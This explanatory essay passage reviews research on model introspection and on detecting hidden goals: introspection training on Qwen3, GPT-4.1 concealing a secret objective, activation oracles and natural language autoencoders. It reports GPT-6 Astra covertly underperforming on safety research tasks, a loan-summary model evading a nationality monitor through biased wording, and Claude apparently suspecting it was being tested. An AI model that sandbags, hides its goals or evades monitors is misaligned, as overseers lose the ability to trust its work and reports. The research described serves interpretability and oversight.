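Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used this task to study what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each choice was between two items, such as two hotels, that differed in five features, and the character gave each feature a weight between −100 and 100. The right choice was the item with the higher weighted total, as in the calculation for rental homes. The researchers trained the models only on the choices, then asked for the weights in a new conversation so that a model could not work them out by looking back at its choices.

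After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the choices of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights. But the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. By 3,000 steps, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. So for part of its training, the model had largely learned what to choose but described its preferences poorly.

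The smaller models eventually chose about as well as the largest, but their reports did not become accurate as the largest model's did. Two of them tended to report the opposite of what their choices implied, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain. In a second family of models, Gemma-4, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of two models. Reports in this family either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so accurate reports do not always lag behind good choices.

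Before this training, the reports of all but the smallest Qwen3 model were already better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the same common sense guided both the choices and the reports. If so, a model can describe its preferences fairly well without any access to them, and an experimenter who tested only sensible preferences might never notice that the access was missing.

The accuracy of the reports also depended on whether the model could reason in writing before answering. When it could, its reports stayed fairly accurate even early in training, though the researchers tried this with only one training run. Perhaps the model considered some hotels, noticed which it favoured, and worked out the weights from that. This would resemble the transparency view, and it would mean that a model can sometimes identify a preference by making choices when it cannot state the preference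 directly.

### Why the layer matters

Atkinson and colleagues next looked for where the preferences were stored. They removed the changes that training had made, one layer after another, and recorded when the choices and reports got worse. This happened five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports than in the version with inaccurate reports. The information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers.

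They suggest that the model already has some way of putting stored information into words, but that this works only if the information is available early enough. A preference that enters later can still affect which of two hotels the model chooses, but the model can't describe it.

To test this, the researchers controlled which layers training could change. A model with 40 layers had given poor reports when training could change all of them. Its reports were much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and useless or worse than useless when it could change only later layers. This is good evidence that where a model stores its preferences affects how well it can report them. The experiment does not identify the process that puts preferences into words, or explain why ordinary training sometimes moves preferences to where that process can use them.

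Roche thought it implausible that the brain keeps all its intentions close to a detector. These models may be able to report a preference only if it is in a suitable place, and training may not put it there. A model may therefore be able to report one goal but not another, even if both affect what it does.

### The mark of a faithful report

Researchers would like to recognise an accurate report without already knowing the right answer. Atkinson and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers would need to establish. A report is faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it also comes from the process that produces that behaviour, so a lucky guess can be faithful without being grounded.

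Their proposed sign of grounding is that choosing and reporting use the same parts of the model. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character. One model in each pair started from the version of Qwen3-32B that reported accurately, and the other from the earlier version. Both learned to choose well, but only the first reported its preferences accurately.

For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of scores using cosine similarity. Suppose there were only three parts, with scores of (3, 0, 1) for reporting and (3, 1, 0) for choosing. Multiplying the matching scores and adding the results gives 9. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths, √10 × √10, gives a similarity of 0.9. If the scores for choosing were (0, 3, 1) instead, the similarity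 would be 0.1.

The average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. To recover the same share of the training's effect, the accurate models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate models.

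This is better evidence of access than accuracy alone because it connects the report to a cause of the choice. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method cannot be used to determine whether an individual model's report is reliable. All the accurate models also came from one version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones from another, so some other difference between the versions might have affected the similarity. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within a single version. Greater similarity was associated with more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

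It is also unclear whether these preferences are the model's own. The model may have learned a fact about Gregor Samsa and used it both to choose for him and to describe his tastes, just as a shop assistant can choose for a customer and describe the customer's tastes without sharing them. The reported numbers would then be accurate, but they would be little evidence of what the model itself is trying to achieve.

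### Unable or unwilling?

A model that denies having a goal may have no access to it, or may have access and hide it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied models that hid a goal they could easily have described. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a user's task, a secret objective, and instructions not to reveal the objective. In one task, the model had to arrange travel for conference visitors while secretly booking only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more.

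The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. In the rest, it gave a right answer and confirmed it. None of these conversations mentioned secret objectives.

Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective when questioned. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to one when it had one, and almost never did when it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives it admitted to with the share of its admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. In response to follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

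Most of this improvement disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit wrong answers that they had written for it. The model had to learn to make the mistakes as well as admit them. In another test, on hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, the training worked much better when the admissions matched what the model believed than when they matched the truth. Both results suggest that the training made the model more willing to say what it took to be true.

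The training may also have made the model less obedient. When a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, which sets out the model's task, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. Revealing the secret also meant disobeying the system prompt, so the model may have revealed it because it had become less obedient. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, but they recommend tests in which an honest answer does not break an instruction.

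The experiment does not show that training can give a model access to goals it could not otherwise report, because the secret objective was in the system prompt, where the model could read it. The trained model could also detect many secret objectives when the researchers questioned it about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, so it did not need special knowledge of its own states. Li and colleagues accept that the method requires a model that can already put its objective into words. Even if the early version of Qwen3-32B were perfectly honest, it might still report the wrong weights.

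In November 2026, OpenAI described a case in which it is hard to tell inability from unwillingness. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on safety research without telling users. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matching tasks as capabilities research. Astra's written reasoning usually contained no clear decision to do less.

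IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says that the gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI excluded refusals and every case in which Astra had written that it would secretly hold back. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded cases in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Written decisions to secretly hold back therefore account for little of the gap. Astra may have had an aim that it never wrote down, or its doubts may have reduced its effort without giving it any aim to report. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was acting strategically and did not find the exact cause.

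### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also try to read a model's activations without relying on the model's own report. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, with tasks such as describing a model's instructions or predicting the words around a piece of text. Each oracle was a copy of the model it would examine. They added the examined model's activations to the oracle's own at certain tokens, then asked it a question in ordinary language.

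One test used models trained to play a guessing game, in which each model gave hints about a secret word such as "gold" or "moon" but never said it. Because the word was not in the text, the oracles had to find it in the model's activations. They named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method. The oracles also did well with two other kinds of secret, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that they often guess wrongly and give no sign of doubt.

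An oracle's stated confidence does not help show whether its answer is right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the guessing game and found them correct on between 17% and 65% of samples. When the secret word was "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Repeating the question twenty times was more useful, because the right answer came up in 75% of the repeats and the wrong one in only 10%. Giving the oracle a list of possible words also made it more accurate, but someone looking for an unknown goal may not have such a list.

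An oracle can also be especially bad at reporting what it should find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested oracles trained on the activations of models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, oracles trained on models hiding other words named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on a model hiding the same word named it only 35% of the time. The word was still detectable inside this last oracle, so the oracle had the information but did not report it.

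In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, so nobody has to supply the correct description. The trained systems recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations.

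This score doesn't ensure that a description is true. If a text is about a royal dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Naming the wrong king could still help the second model reconstruct the activation, because he fits the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

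The researchers also tested whether the descriptions concern something that affects the model's behaviour. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activations. About half the time, this changed the ending as they intended, often to "mouse" or "house". For this plan at least, the description corresponded to something that helped to produce the words.

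Checking a description of what a model believes is harder. The autoencoders often produced descriptions saying that Claude suspected it was being tested, even when it had not said so. The researchers had no independent way to know what Claude believed, so they checked whether these descriptions varied as expected. They were more common in tests than in real use, and less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports using the descriptions as a general measure, but it does not show that any particular one is right.

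In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to hide a word, then used the method to turn the difference into text. The text revealed the word for most of the trained models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so a trained tendency can sometimes be detected before anyone has raised the subject. But these models had learned one narrow habit, and the method did less well than the best alternatives at detecting broader harmful tendencies.

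Finding a hidden word mostly tests whether a reader can recover content. Someone who learns that a model is representing "moon" still doesn't know whether the model is trying to hide the word, hint at it or guess it. An oracle can give an answer to that too, but its success at naming words does not show that the answer is reliable.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had turned towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Lindsey argued that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations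 directly.

### Is there a definite goal to report?

All these methods assume there is a fact about what a model is aiming at. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that it is hard to attribute beliefs and goals to current models, and that in the worst case the evidence might not determine a single answer. They discuss deception, but their argument also applies to other aims.

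Smith and colleagues compare models with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could learn more by acting sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. They describe a similar problem with a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to evade the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of harsh wording with no further aim.

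Role-play adds another difficulty. When a prompt tells a model to pursue a secret objective, the model may adopt the objective or may play a character who has it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 correctly admitted that it had instructions to book American Airlines, but this does not show whether it had any aim beyond following them.

Some reports of goals can still be meaningful despite this argument. Atkinson and colleagues could check their models' reports because the models' choices implied definite weights, whether or not anyone would call those weights goals. Researchers can also rule out many descriptions by changing the circumstances, as the dog's owner can. They then learn how the model would behave in other situations, which is part of the causal role that makes a state a goal or an intention.

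Suppose a travel model keeps booking flights with one airline, which usually also offers the shortest journeys, and says that it is trying to save its users time. This statement is true only if the model would switch airlines when another offered a shorter journey, in real bookings as well as in obvious tests. To count as a report of the model's goal, the statement must also depend on this tendency. If researchers retrained the model to favour the airline regardless of journey time, it should stop saying that it is trying to save time, even if nobody had trained it to describe itself differently. It should also say that it favours the airline, even when its instructions or training encouraged it to deny this.

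The model might fail the first of these tests without lying. It might choose the shorter journey in some conversations and the airline in others, depending on small changes in wording. It would then have no settled aim of either kind, and could truthfully report only which flights it tends to book and when.
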